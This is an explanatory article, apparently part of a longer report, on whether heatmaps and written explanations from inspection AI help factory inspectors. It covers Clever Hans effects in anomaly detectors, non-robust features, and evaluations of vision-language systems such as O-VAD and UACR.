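By simulating errors, Müller and colleagues could measure the effect of each kind, but they couldn't show how common misplaced highlights are in real factories. Other work is unlikely to show this either, because most papers on industrial inspection present heatmaps without testing whether the highlighted pixels affected the model's output, according to *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026). Real errors may also be easier to recognise than simulated ones. At Siemens, for example, dust can mislead the software, and a worker may see the dust under the coloured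 patch.

The participants' experience also differed, but this is probably not the main reason for the different results. The Siemens workers had almost 14 years' experience on average, while the chocolate study used students. In the circuit board task, the heatmap raised the share of defects found by 11.0 percentage points for the workers and by 11.3 points for the online participants, who had no such experience.

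How a factory uses the software could affect which experiment its inspectors' situation more closely resembles. In the Siemens experiment, workers saw every board. In the scheme that Rožanec and colleagues propose, software handles the clear cases and sends uncertain ones to an inspector with hints about where the defect may be. The hints are most likely to be wrong in these uncertain cases, so the inspector would see a larger share of misplaced highlights than in tests on ordinary products.

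Medical studies don't settle which result is more typical. The review *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* found that 76 of 87 studies comparing people alone with people using AI reported positive outcomes. But explanations and displays of uncertainty had both good and bad effects.

### How many dismissed flags were real

Neither paper addresses how many of the flags that people dismissed were correct, but this can be calculated from the published error rates, and the results of the two experiments are close. The Siemens result is a range because the paper does not report which of the software's five mistakes the workers accepted.

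| Experiment | Dismissed flags that were real, without highlights | Dismissed flags that were real, with highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Siemens circuit boards | 59–68% | 38–41% |
| Chocolate, experiment 1 | 54% | 36% |
| Chocolate, experiment 2 | 67% | 40% |

Dismissals were more often correct with highlights in all three cases, but more than a third of the dismissed flags were still on defective products. In the second chocolate experiment, most of these flags had a misplaced highlight box.

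The shares are this high because defects were common in the tests and most flags were correct. Of the 29 boards that the Siemens software flagged, 26 were defective. In the hypothetical factory in the opening section, only 19.3% of flags are correct. If an inspector there were as good as the average Siemens worker with a heatmap, a flagged part in which the inspector found no defect would still have a just under 2% chance of being defective. If the inspector were only as good as the average worker who saw the score alone, the chance would be roughly 4 to 6%. Both figures are above the factory's 1% limit, so it should still hold the part. These estimates are rough because the Siemens software raised only three false flags.

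### Defects that people cannot see

In both factory tasks, people could see the defect once they looked at it. A missing component is easy to recognise beside a photograph of a complete board. In the second chocolate experiment, participants answered correctly 98% of the time when the box was in the right place. The highlights helped by shortening the search. Neither experiment shows that a heatmap helps with a defect that people can't perceive, such as a crack below the surface.

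There is reason to expect that highlights would not help when the defect is invisible. *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations* (2024) describes people using a heatmap by looking for important features in the image, seeing which features the heatmap marks as important to the model, and judging whether the two match. If the defect leaves no visible feature, they have nothing to compare with the highlight, so they cannot tell a correct highlight over a hidden crack from a false alarm.

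In the chocolate experiments, the closest parallel to such a highlight is the false flag, a box on an intact bar in a mould with no visible faults. In the second experiment, participants passed 93% of these moulds, and did so faster than when there was no box. If inspectors treated hidden cracks the same way, they would pass nearly all the cracked parts. This is only a guess, because inspectors of safety-critical parts might be more cautious than students looking at chocolate.

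No published experiment appears to have tested it, and no other team seems to have repeated either factory experiment. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) reused a heatmap from the Siemens study and added an explanation written by a language model, but it measured how well people felt they understood the heatmap and how much they trusted it. The explanation also included the accuracy gains at Siemens, which could increase trust without helping people judge whether this heatmap was right.

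Testing people's judgement is more informative than asking whether they feel they understand a heatmap. *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues, 2020) found that highlights helped people learn about some image features that affected a network, but gave them very limited help in predicting its output for new images.

Eye research offers a closer comparison, because one model there finds a pattern few researchers had studied. Neural networks can tell a person's sex from a retinal photograph. In *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images*, heatmaps for women with diabetic eye disease mostly marked the centre of the retina, while those for men marked the optic disc and the outer blood vessels. The researchers concluded only that the useful information might lie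 in different regions for women and men, and the heatmaps did not show what differed in those regions.

*Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters* describes earlier work in which researchers measured known features of the retina, such as the paths of blood vessels and the shape of the optic disc. Women's retinas had higher green and blue intensities and a more oval disc. Given a random man and woman, a formula using such features correctly identified which was which about 78% of the time, compared with 93 to 97% for neural networks tested on other groups of people. The measured features may explain part of what the networks detect, but probably not all of it.

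In that case, the researchers could check the networks against each person's recorded sex without seeing the pattern themselves. A test of heatmaps on hidden defects would need an equally independent record. A factory could photograph parts, have inspectors judge the photographs, and then cut the parts open to check for defects. For each photograph, the factory would randomly choose whether an inspector saw no highlight, the software's highlight, or a highlight in a random place. If inspectors rejected as many defective parts with random highlights as with the software's, the location of the highlight would not be helping them judge the parts.

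Even when nobody can see a defect in the photograph, a heatmap could show a technician where to aim an ultrasonic probe or a microscope, or where to cut the part. The new examination could then find one.

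## Photographs of manufactured parts: detectors that respond to the wrong features

A heatmap can show a technician where to aim a probe only if the model flagged the part because of a defect at that spot. A model can also flag a defective part because of something else in the photograph, such as camera noise or wood grain. The flag is still correct, but the model may miss the next defect if the noise or grain changes.

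Researchers call this the Clever Hans effect, after a horse in Berlin that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping its hoof. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) recounts that a commission of experts had apparently verified the horse's ability before the psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that it was reading cues in the questioner's posture. The horse failed whenever the questioner didn't know the answer. Seeing it answer more questions correctly would never have revealed its reliance on these cues. The same paper describes an image classifier that recognised horses almost perfectly because many of the horse pictures carried a copyright tag.

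### How noise can produce a correct flag

A simple anomaly detector stores photographs of defect-free parts and measures how much a new photograph differs from the most similar ones. It squares the difference in brightness at each pixel, adds up the squares, and flags the part if the total is above a threshold.

Suppose a photograph has 10,000 pixels, and camera noise makes each one differ by 0.1 from the stored photograph. The detector squares each difference and adds up the results, so the noise contributes 100 to the score. A scratch that changes 50 pixels by 1 each contributes 50. The scratched part scores about 150 and an unscratched part scores about 100. With a threshold of 125, the detector flags only the scratched part, although two-thirds of its score comes from noise.

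Now suppose the factory installs software that removes the noise from new photographs. The stored photographs still contain their own noise, so the noise contribution falls by about half, to 50. The scratched part now scores 100 and passes. No test on the old photographs would have shown that improving the photographs makes the detector worse.

### Tracing a score back to the pixels

*The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (Kauffmann, Ruff and colleagues, 2020) examines three kinds of detector for this problem. The first, a kernel density estimator, works much like the example above. The second, an autoencoder, is a network that compresses a photograph and rebuilds it. It learns to rebuild photographs of sound parts, so a badly rebuilt photograph suggests a defect. The third, a deep one-class model, uses a network trained on other images to convert the photograph into a list of features,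 then measures how unusual those features are.

The researchers used two sets of images. MNIST-C contains handwritten digits that software has altered in known ways. MVTec contains photographs of 15 kinds of product and material, such as bottles, zippers and wood, with the defects outlined by hand.

To find out which pixels produced each score, they used layer-wise relevance propagation. This method starts with the final score and works backwards through the calculation, dividing the score at each step among the values that went into it. For the kernel density estimator, it first divides the score among the stored photographs, with the largest shares going to the most similar ones. It then divides each photograph's share among the pixels:

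pixel's share = photograph's share × (difference at that pixel)² / (sum of all squared differences).

With a single stored photograph, each scratched pixel in the example would receive 1 and each noisy pixel 0.01. In a deep network, the method repeats the division layer by layer down to the pixels.

Kauffmann and colleagues then compared each heatmap with the outlined defect using cosine similarity, which is 100% if the relevance is spread evenly over exactly the outlined area and 0% if none of it falls inside. They subtracted this similarity from the detector's accuracy to get a "Clever Hans score". As in the loom study, accuracy is how often the detector scores a defective part above a sound one. The table shows the product with the highest Clever Hans score for each detector. The third column is calculated from the other two.

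| Detector and product | Accuracy | Match with the outlined defect | Clever Hans score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel density estimator, wood | 94.7 | 32.1 | 62.6 |
| Autoencoder, bottle | 95.0 | 25.9 | 69.1 |
| Deep one-class model, toothbrush | 96.4 | 20.4 | 76.0 |

For a piece of wood with small holes, the kernel density estimator's heatmap mostly marked the wood's natural stripes. The autoencoder flagged a bottle with a large contamination at its centre, but its heatmap marked fine details near the outside. For an open zipper, the deep model's heatmap marked the border between the fabric and the white background.

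The Clever Hans score is a rough measure. A low match can mean that the detector used only part of the defect. If a heatmap lay entirely inside a defect but covered only a tenth of it, the match would be 32%, about the same as for the wood. A high match doesn't rule out a problem either. In the scratch example, the match would be 99%, because cosine similarity gives little weight to faint relevance spread over thousands of pixels, even when that relevance adds up to most of the detector's score.

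Kauffmann and colleagues attribute the errors mainly to the design of the detectors. In images with many pixels, stored photographs tend to be about equally far from a new one, so the kernel density estimator in effect measures the difference from an average photograph, and every piece of wood differs from that average in its stripes. An autoencoder may rebuild a stain more easily than a harmless detail, and a deep model's features may leave out the changes that matter. If this is right, collecting more photographs of sound parts won't solve the problem.

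As a remedy, the researchers put the three detectors' scores on the same scale and averaged them. On MVTec, the average was less accurate than the deep model alone but had a lower Clever Hans score. The researchers expected it to perform better under new conditions but did not test this.

### Better photographs, more missed defects

Four years later, part of the same group ran such a test in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues, 2024). They used a simple detector based on squared pixel differences and a more sophisticated one called PatchCore. PatchCore compares small patches of a photograph with stored patches from sound parts and scores the part by its most unusual patch. The study covers the five MVTec products on which the simple detector did well. The figures below come from the 2024 version. A later version appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence*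 in 2025, according to the references in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025).

The simple detector's heatmaps mostly marked the real defects but also showed some relevance in the background. To find out what the background contributed, the researchers added a step that converts the image into waves of different frequencies and back again. This step leaves the score unchanged but lets relevance propagation divide the score by frequency as well as by pixel. Gradual changes in brightness have low frequencies, while differences between neighbouring pixels have high ones. The real defects appeared mostly in the middle frequencies. At high frequencies, the detector was responding to printed text on capsules, specks on pills and the individual bristles of toothbrushes.

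The researchers then changed how software shrank the photographs to 224 by 224 pixels. The original method copied single pixels and skipped the rest, which left a lot of high-frequency noise. The new method smoothed neighbouring pixels together, a standard improvement called antialiasing. With this change, the share of defects that the simple detector missed rose from 4% to 26%.

The next table gives F1 scores, which combine sensitivity and predictive value. A perfect detector scores 1. "Blur" means the researchers blurred every image before training and testing.

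| Product | Simple detector, old → new method | Simple detector with blur, new method | PatchCore, old → new method | PatchCore with blur, new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle | 0.90 → 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.92 → 0.91 | 1.00 |
| Capsule | 0.91 → 0.73 | 0.92 | 0.90 → 0.88 | 0.95 |
| Pill | 0.92 → 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.92 → 0.88 | 0.93 |
| Toothbrush | 0.93 → 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.89 → 0.64 | 0.98 |
| Wood | 0.93 → 0.67 | 0.93 | 0.98 → 0.96 | 0.95 |
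| Average | 0.92 → 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.92 → 0.85 | 0.96 |

The two detectors failed on different products. One adds up every pixel, so it did badly on wood, which has fine detail all over. PatchCore looks for the single worst patch, so it handled the wood, but it did badly on toothbrushes. The researchers suggest that smoothing had made the thin bent bristles too faint to detect. That can't be the whole explanation, because PatchCore did very well on toothbrushes when trained and tested on blurred images.

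Another remedy is to change how much large differences count. The detector can add up the plain differences, their squares or their fourth powers. The table shows how each choice would affect the scratch example, alongside the study's average F1 scores.

| Power of the difference | Noise contribution | Scratch contribution | Share from noise | F1 in the study, old → new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
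| 1 | 1,000 | 50 | 95% | 0.93 → 0.74 |
| 2 | 100 | 50 | 67% | 0.92 → 0.80 |
| 4 | 1 | 50 | 2% | 0.91 → 0.83 |

Higher powers helped, though much less than the example suggests, probably because real noise includes some large differences. Blurring worked better. On the original images, the simple detector scored 0.94 with blur and 0.92 without it, so the detectors didn't need the high frequencies. This may not hold for products with finer defects, such as hairline cracks. A crack one pixel wide is a high-frequency feature, so blurring could remove it.

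Lowering the threshold might also recover many of the missed defects. In the example, a threshold of 75 would again separate the scratched part from the sound one. But someone would have to notice that the images had changed, and Kauffmann and colleagues argue that such adjustments must be repeated for every new use of a detector.

### Predictive patterns that people can't see

In the 2020 study, the right pixels are those inside outlines drawn by people. If a hidden crack also changed the surface very slightly outside the outline, a detector that responded to the change would get a high Clever Hans score, even though it might be using a real sign of the defect.

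The best-known evidence that models use patterns people can't perceive comes from research on adversarial examples, which are images with tiny changes that make a network misclassify them, although they look the same to a person. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that many of these changes work by altering patterns that help predict what is in an ordinary image.

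They define a feature as any number that a program can calculate from an image x. Let y be +1 for one class, such as defective parts, and −1 for the other. A feature f, scaled to average zero, is useful if it tends to be positive for the first class and negative for the second:

average of y × f(x) > 0.

It is robustly useful if this remains true after the worst small change δ that an attacker is allowed to make to each image:

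average of [the lowest value of y × f(x + δ)] > 0.

A useful feature that fails the second condition is "non-robust". Suppose defective parts are 0.001 brighter than sound ones on a scale from 0 to 1. That is about a quarter of one step on a typical camera's 256-step scale, so nobody could see it. If each pixel also varies randomly by about 0.05, a single pixel is almost useless for telling the two groups apart. But the average of 10,000 pixels varies by only 0.0005, so a threshold halfway between the groups would classify about 84% of parts correctly. If a change in the lamp then made every image 0.001 brighter, the same threshold would flag about 84% of the sound parts.

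Ilyas and colleagues tested whether real networks use such features. They made very small changes to training images until a network classified them as something else, then relabelled each image with the network's new classification. A picture that a person would still see as a dog might now be labelled "cat". They trained new networks on these images and tested those networks on ordinary, correctly labelled ones.

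| Training images | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on a reduced ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, new labels chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, each class always given the same wrong label | 43.7% | 64.4% |

CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so guessing would be right 10% of the time. The last row is the most surprising, because if all the training dogs were labelled "cat", a network that learned from visible features would call every dog in the test a cat. The networks must have learned a good deal from the tiny changes instead.

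Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, found that the altered images also contained faint traces of robust features, which explain part of the effect. These traces could account for at least 23.5 percentage points of one model's 88% accuracy. They explain less of the result in the last row, where the visible features consistently pointed to the wrong label.

Other adversarial examples don't depend on useful patterns. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, constructed some that exploit faults in a particular classifier, and Ilyas and colleagues accept that these exist. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls them "adversarial bugs" and describes them as blind spots of a particular set of model weights. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions how useful non-robust features are in general, arguing that if they were as useful as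 natural features, networks should be able to learn good general-purpose representations from them alone.

These replies narrow the claim but don't refute it. At least some patterns that people can't see do predict the labels in ordinary image collections. But the experiments used photographs of everyday objects, so they don't show that photographs of metal parts contain invisible signs of cracks.

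### Artefact or sign of a defect

A pattern in a photograph can predict the label and still have nothing to do with the part. Buckner (2020) points out in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* that researchers tend to divide patterns into signal and noise and overlook artefacts. An artefact comes partly from the instrument or the processing, but unlike random noise it can carry useful information. For example, a lens flare shows where the light source was and how bright it was, even though the bright disc in the image is not an object in the scene.

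The Gibbs phenomenon is an example from mathematics. If a program approximates a sudden jump in a signal by adding smooth waves, the result overshoots next to the jump. The overshoot shows where the jump is but gives the wrong height for the signal there.

Buckner also warns against dismissing a pattern because people can't see it. Many birds have an extra type of colour-detecting cell, so another bird may see strong contrasts in plumage that looks dull to a person. Those contrasts are real features of the feathers. Buckner (2021) later argued that a network's classification of an adversarial example may even be correct.

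Whether a pattern counts as an artefact depends partly on what people want to know. For example, a tiny raised burr on a metal part might reflect the lamp into the camera and cause a flare at the other end of the photograph. A detector could learn that flares predict burrs. Its heatmap would then mark the flare, and an inspector who looked at that spot would find smooth metal. The detector would be right that the part has a burr but wrong about where it is. If the factory fitted a lens hood, the flares would disappear and the detector would stop finding burrs.

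*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) distinguishes two kinds of non-robust features. Some look meaningless alone but are entangled with patterns that people can recognise. Others are artefacts of how the images were collected and are unrelated to anything recognisable. In a factory, a faint texture at the edge of a scratch would be of the first kind. If workers had photographed most of the defective parts on one bench, a speck of dust on that bench's camera would be of the second kind. Either kind could give a detector excellent accuracy on the factory's test images.

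### Tests that don't depend on human eyesight

Pfungst found out what the horse was responding to by changing one condition and watching the result. A factory can test a detector the same way, even if nobody can see which features it is responding to.

Software can replace the marked region with the same region from a sound part and score the photograph again. If the score stays high, the detector flagged the part for some other reason. Painting the region black is a poor test, because a black patch is itself an anomaly. Engineers should also replace a few regions chosen at random to see how much the editing alone changes the score. *All I Hear is Noise* (2026) describes a removal test in which Haynes and colleagues hid the lungs in chest X-rays, and some COVID-19 classifiers performed as well as before.

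Engineers can also test a suspected cause by adding it to images. In a 2024 study by Kauffmann and colleagues, CLIP, a general image model, seemed to recognise garbage trucks partly by a text logo in the corner of the photograph. When the researchers pasted a similar logo into every truck picture, accuracy fell from 85.0% to 80.5%, and more than half of the errors were other trucks classified as garbage trucks. After they removed five of the model's internal features that responded strongly to text, accuracy was 85.2% without the logo and 85.0% with it. Removing 20 features lowered both figures to 81.2%.

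Editing a photograph shows which features the model uses, but not whether the part is defective. The factory has to take new photographs to find out whether the pattern is on the part.

| Change | Pattern from the camera or lighting | Pattern on the part |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the photograph | Random noise changes, but a speck on the lens remains | It remains |
| Turn the part by 90 degrees | A lens speck stays in the same place in the image | It turns with the part |
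| Move the lamp | A reflection moves or disappears | It remains, perhaps fainter |
| Use another camera | It usually disappears or changes | It remains if the camera is sharp enough |

Samsung's engineers used the same reasoning when they turned wafers in the cleaning machine. The factory could also reduce noise by averaging ten photographs of every part, including the stored ones. In the example, the noise contribution would then fall from 100 to 10, while the scratch would still contribute 50. The 2024 study changed only the software that shrank the images, so it doesn't show how much a new camera or lamp would affect a detector.

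A pattern that turns with the part could still be dirt or a harmless texture. Cleaning the part would test for dirt. Buckner suggests triangulation, which means checking the same question with methods that work differently. Comparing several neural networks is a weak form of this, because separately trained networks tend to learn similar non-robust features, as Ilyas and colleagues found. An ultrasonic scan would be a stronger check.

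The factory can also check whether flagged parts fail more often, much as chip factories use electrical tests to judge flags that nobody can confirm. Suppose it takes 200 flagged parts whose defects experts could not confirm, and 200 unflagged parts made on the same machine during the same days. It runs all 400 on a test rig, and the staff who record the failures don't know which parts were flagged. If 12 flagged parts and two unflagged parts fail, chance alone would produce such an uneven split only about 1% of the time. The detector is then responding to something linked to failure, even though nobody has seen it.

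The matching is essential because, if most of the flagged parts came from a worn machine, the detector might have learned only to recognise that machine's tool marks. Those marks would predict failure until the factory replaced the tool, but might not afterwards.

Buckner's strongest test is whether changing the pattern changes the outcome. The factory could polish the marked surface on a random half of the flagged parts before the endurance test. If the polished parts failed less often than the unpolished ones, something at the surface was probably contributing to the failures. If they failed just as often, the pattern might still be a sign of a deeper crack. Buckner accepts that requiring a causal effect may be too strict for some purposes. Inspection is one of them, since a reliable sign of a crack is enough reason to reject a part.

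### What an explanation can't prove

A heatmap is faithful if the pixels it marks affected the model's output in the way it shows. In relevance propagation, the pixels' shares are meant to add up to the model's score, but this doesn't make them faithful, because countless other divisions would give the same total. There is little dispute about how to divide the simple detector's score, since each pixel adds its own squared difference. A deep network combines pixels in complicated ways, so researchers have to choose rules for dividing its score. For example, one setting in the method favours positive contributions over negative ones, and changing it alters the heatmap but not the score.

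In their 2020 study, Kauffmann and colleagues treated the autoencoder's rebuilt image as fixed to make the heatmap calculation manageable, although the network produces that image from the photograph. In their example of a contaminated bottle, the contamination at the centre might have spoiled the rebuilt image near the outside. The heatmap would then mark the outside even though the contamination caused the error. The researchers could have checked by pasting a clean centre into the photograph and scoring it again, but the paper reports no such test. Their conclusion that the autoencoder used the wrong features is plausible, but the heatmap alone doesn't prove it.

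Even a faithful heatmap shows only what the model used, and people have to decide whether the model should have used it. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) describes a pneumonia model that relied on markers that particular hospitals added to X-rays. Anyone who saw a heatmap over such a marker would know something was wrong, because a marker isn't part of the lung, but an inspector who sees a highlight on bare metal has no such clue.

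Looking inside the network may not help either. *Deep Neural Networks and Scientific Representation* describes artificial neurons that seem to respond to confusing mixtures of features, and warns that some of a network's internal values may have no meaning people could interpret. Ilyas and colleagues similarly argue from their experiments that no explanation of a model can be both meaningful to people and faithful to the model as long as it relies on non-robust features. If a detector did find hidden cracks from tiny changes across the whole surface, a faithful heatmap might look like random speckles, and a heatmap with one neat patch of colour would leave out most of what the detector used.

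## Written explanations from vision-language models

Some inspection software explains a flag in writing instead of with a heatmap. The text is easier to read, but it may reflect the calculation that led to the flag even less than a heatmap does.

A vision-language model takes images and text and produces text. It converts the image into numbers, processes them together with the question, and writes its answer a word or part of a word at a time, choosing a likely continuation of everything so far. An inspector can ask whether a part has a defect, what kind, where, and what the evidence is. The model generates every answer this way, so the reason it gives is another output, not a record of the calculation behind its verdict. If it writes that a bracket is bent at the left corner, the bend may be real and may have led the model to flag the part, but fluent wording is not evidence of either.

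*ADClaw* (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that finalizes its verdict before writing the explanation, so the explanation can't have influenced the verdict. If a model writes its reasoning first, that text can affect the verdict, but so can image features that the text never mentions.

The connection between the explanation and the cause of the flag is weakest when another program flagged the photograph. In the system that Li, Chen and Yang (2026) describe in *UACR*, a small anomaly detector scores every photograph, and a language model examines those the detector flags or nearly flags. The model receives the photograph, three pictures of sound parts and the inspection rules, but not the detector's calculation. If camera noise had set off the detector, the model might give a harmless scratch as the reason.

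### How O-VAD writes a report

*O-VAD* (Yuan, Long and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that writes reports on videos of industrial processes. OpenAI's GPT-5 lists the objects in the video, and other software outlines and tracks them. A vision-language model then compares pairs of frames and records any obvious change to each object, such as a dent or a leak. Finally, it uses these notes, a caption and some of the frames to work out what should have happened and to name any anomaly, its cause and its severity.

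The system gives each suspected anomaly a confidence from 0 to 1. It keeps those above 0.8 and drops those below 0.2 without further checks. For the rest, the model re-examines the frames. If an anomaly starts at 0.6 and the model confirms it with confidence 0.7, the final confidence is 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42. If the model rejects it with the same confidence, the final confidence is 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18. The system keeps anything that scores at least 0.3. Like Pratt & Whitney's old procedure, this check misses wrong findings made with high confidence.

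Readers can check specific claims in the notes. For example, in a video of a laboratory machine with a row of pipettes, O-VAD reported that a single tip had released a drop in frames 30 to 40. Qwen3-VL-32B, a vision-language model from Alibaba, reported normal operation for the same video.

The notes also affect the verdicts. When the researchers removed the tracking stage, O-VAD called every video normal in three of the four product groups. On screws, the share of anomalous videos it found fell from 70% to zero. Yet an automatic measure of how closely its anomaly labels matched the correct ones rose from 0.78 to 0.94. The experiment does not show that the reasons in any one report produced its verdict.

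### What the five experts rated

The researchers recruited five people they call domain experts, all graduate researchers with experience in industrial vision or robotics. The five watched ten videos from Phys-AD, a collection in which a robot arm or motor presses, turns or stretches objects. Seven of the videos showed an anomaly. After each video, they read anonymous reports from O-VAD, Qwen3-VL-32B and an earlier system, URF-ZS-HVAA. They rated each report on nine criteria from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), then ranked the three for use in practice. Another model, GPT-4o, graded the same reports on every criterion except timing.

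| Is the report right about, or good at, this? | Qwen, people | O-VAD, people | Qwen, GPT-4o | O-VAD, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether there is an anomaly | 2.70 | 4.98 | 2.60 | 4.60 |
| The type of anomaly | 2.60 | 4.26 | 1.80 | 1.80 |
| The affected object | 3.94 | 4.46 | 2.60 | 3.20 |
| When it happened | 2.32 | 3.96 | not graded | not graded |
| Matching the video, with nothing invented | 3.28 | 4.10 | 4.90 | 3.90 |
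| Covering all the important changes | 3.36 | 4.58 | 4.00 | 3.90 |
| Sound reasoning about causes | 3.02 | 4.30 | 3.70 | 3.60 |
| Letting an operator act without the video | 2.84 | 4.16 | 2.30 | 3.40 |
| Overall quality | 3.00 | 4.28 | 2.70 | 3.50 |

The raters ranked O-VAD first in 41 of 50 cases, and none of URF-ZS-HVAA's average scores exceeded 1.24. The fifth criterion, which the paper calls faithfulness, concerns whether the text matches the video. Raters weren't asked whether the stated reason had caused the verdict, and they couldn't have learned that by watching the video.

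GPT-4o preferred Qwen's explanations even though it gave Qwen much lower marks for detecting anomalies. Yuan and colleagues attribute this to AI graders' known bias towards fluent writing, and think the human raters marked down explanations of wrong verdicts. If so, the human ratings depended partly on knowing which verdicts were wrong.

### Flags on normal videos

Raters gave Qwen's verdicts alone an average score of 3.37 on the seven anomalous videos and 1.13 on the three normal ones. The researchers suggest that Qwen reports anomalies by default. The raters evidently thought it was wrong about all three normal videos, but three videos are too few to establish a general tendency.

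The full tests on three datasets are better evidence. In the next table, the shares for normal videos are calculated from the published accuracy, predictive value and sensitivity. O-VAD's figure for Phys-AD is rough because its published averages are slightly inconsistent with each other.

| Dataset | Qwen: anomalous videos flagged | Qwen: normal videos flagged | O-VAD: anomalous videos flagged | O-VAD: normal videos flagged |
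|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phys-AD (objects under test) | 37% | about 34% | 63% | about half |
| LiquidAD (laboratory pipettes) | 8% | about 10% | 95% | about 93% |
| IPAD (factory equipment) | 70% | about 71% | 95% | about 94% |

Qwen consistently flagged normal videos about as often as anomalous ones. About 70% of the Phys-AD test videos contain an anomaly, compared with 72% of the videos Qwen flagged. It flagged few videos in one dataset and most of them in another, so the low score of 1.13 doesn't show that it consistently tends to raise false alarms.

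O-VAD did somewhat better on Phys-AD but flagged nearly everything in the other two datasets. Its accuracy on Phys-AD was 59.2%, while a program that called every video anomalous would have scored about 70%. The raters' average of 4.98 implies that they considered all ten of its verdicts correct. A system with 59.2% accuracy would get all ten randomly chosen videos right only about once in 190 tries, so the human evaluation makes O-VAD look much more reliable than the full test does.

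O-VAD also gave wrong reasons for real faults. In one video, a magnet that looked like an ordinary red plastic block had lost its magnetism and fell off a board. O-VAD reported that the gripper had crushed and dropped it. In another, a pressing tool bent because a button was stuck, and O-VAD reported that excessive force had damaged the tool. An inspector who found the gripper working might dismiss the first flag, much as people in the chocolate experiments dismissed correct verdicts after checking a misplaced box.

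### Describing a defect and detecting one

*MMAD* (2024), by Jiang, Li and colleagues, is a larger test that uses still photographs. It has 39,672 multiple-choice questions about 8,366 images of 38 kinds of product. GPT-4V drafted the questions from images with the true defects marked in red, and 26 people spent more than 200 hours checking them. In the original tests, human experts averaged 86.7% correct, ordinary people 78.7%, and the best model, GPT-4o, 74.9%.

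ADClaw has the highest recent average found, at 82.1%. EVAD, a system described in *Inspect Before You Decide* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026), is close behind. The table gives percentages of correct answers. The Gemini and GPT-5.5 scores come from the EVAD paper.

| Who answered | All seven tasks | Is there a defect? | Where is it? | What does it look like? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 86.7 | 95.2 | 92.3 | 83.3 |
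| Ordinary people | 78.7 | 86.9 | 85.6 | 71.3 |
| ADClaw | 82.1 | 75.0 | 76.2 | 80.7 |
| EVAD | 81.4 | 78.9 | 71.6 | 78.2 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 81.2 | 83.1 | 67.2 | 80.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 75.8 | 70.0 | 62.3 | 76.0 |
| Guessing | 28.6 | 50.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 |

On average, the best systems now beat ordinary people. ADClaw is within three points of the experts at describing defects, but 20 points behind them at deciding whether a defect exists. Questions about the product itself, such as what it is, also raise ADClaw's average, because it answered 95% of them correctly. An inspector who judged such a system by the quality of its descriptions would trust its verdicts too much.

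The description questions are multiple-choice and assume that a defect is present, so they don't show what a model would write about a part without one. *RobustMAD* (2026) also objects that multiple-choice questions don't resemble the open-ended ones that come up in real inspections. GPT-5.5 is the newest commercial model in the comparison, and later models may do better.

### Interpretability measured by keywords

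Li and colleagues claim that UACR improves interpretability by over 15%, measured with two automatic scores and no human raters. TypeF1 combines the share of real anomalies whose type the system names correctly with the share of its flags whose type it names correctly. ExplainHit is the share of real anomalies for which the explanation contains the required keywords.

On the MVTec photographs, UACR scored 85.1% on TypeF1, up from 69.8% with an earlier method of choosing images for the language model, and 94.9% on ExplainHit. These results are useful because an operator needs the right name for a defect. But ExplainHit gives a sentence containing "scratch" and "edge" the same score whether or not the scratch caused the flag. It also excludes false flags, so it doesn't measure how often the system writes a convincing reason for rejecting a sound part.

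The training method doesn't connect the explanation to the flag either. The language model learns to reproduce reference explanations, so it learns what people expect to read about a certain kind of defect. During training, errors in the verdict count ten times as much as errors in the explanation.

The model can also overrule the detector. Average accuracy across four datasets rose from 83.5% with the detector alone to 93.2% with UACR. But the model works with images of at most 147,456 pixels, or 384 by 384 for a square image. If the detector correctly flagged a crack too faint for the model to recognise, the model could label the part normal. The factory would then have a written statement that the part was sound, based on another failed recheck of the same photograph.

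### Judging a reason without knowing the answer

The O-VAD raters judged whether the reported defect type matched the true one, and the automatic scores for UACR and MMAD also rely on known answers. An inspector with an unconfirmed flag has no such answer. Text that mentions a crack at the left corner helps if the inspector can then see the crack, but if the corner looks smooth, the inspector can't tell from the text whether the crack is hidden or doesn't exist.

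If a model writes convincing reasons as often for its false flags as for its correct ones, a convincing reason is no more informative than the verdict of the 5% expert in the opening section. Longer explanations would help only if the model wrote better ones for real defects than for false flags, or mentioned something the inspector could check.

A factory could measure this by adapting the heatmap test for hidden defects so that some inspectors see only the flag and others also read the explanation. Explanations that led inspectors to reject more sound parts without finding more defects would be persuasive but uninformative.

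### Systems that gather more evidence

A review from Hunan University and partners in China, the United States and Singapore discusses software that seeks more evidence before deciding, an approach it calls agentic manufacturing visual inspection. The review starts from the difference between an anomaly and a defect. 科学网, a Chinese science news site, summarises it in a notice, *工程·新视界｜从“报警”到“判断”* (2026), whose title includes "from alarm to judgement".

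For each part, the system records what it has observed and which questions remain open, then chooses the next step. If it needs more evidence, it can photograph the part from another angle or under different lighting, find a suitable reference part or process document, measure the part, or ask a person to recheck it. It then decides whether it can reach a verdict or needs to continue.

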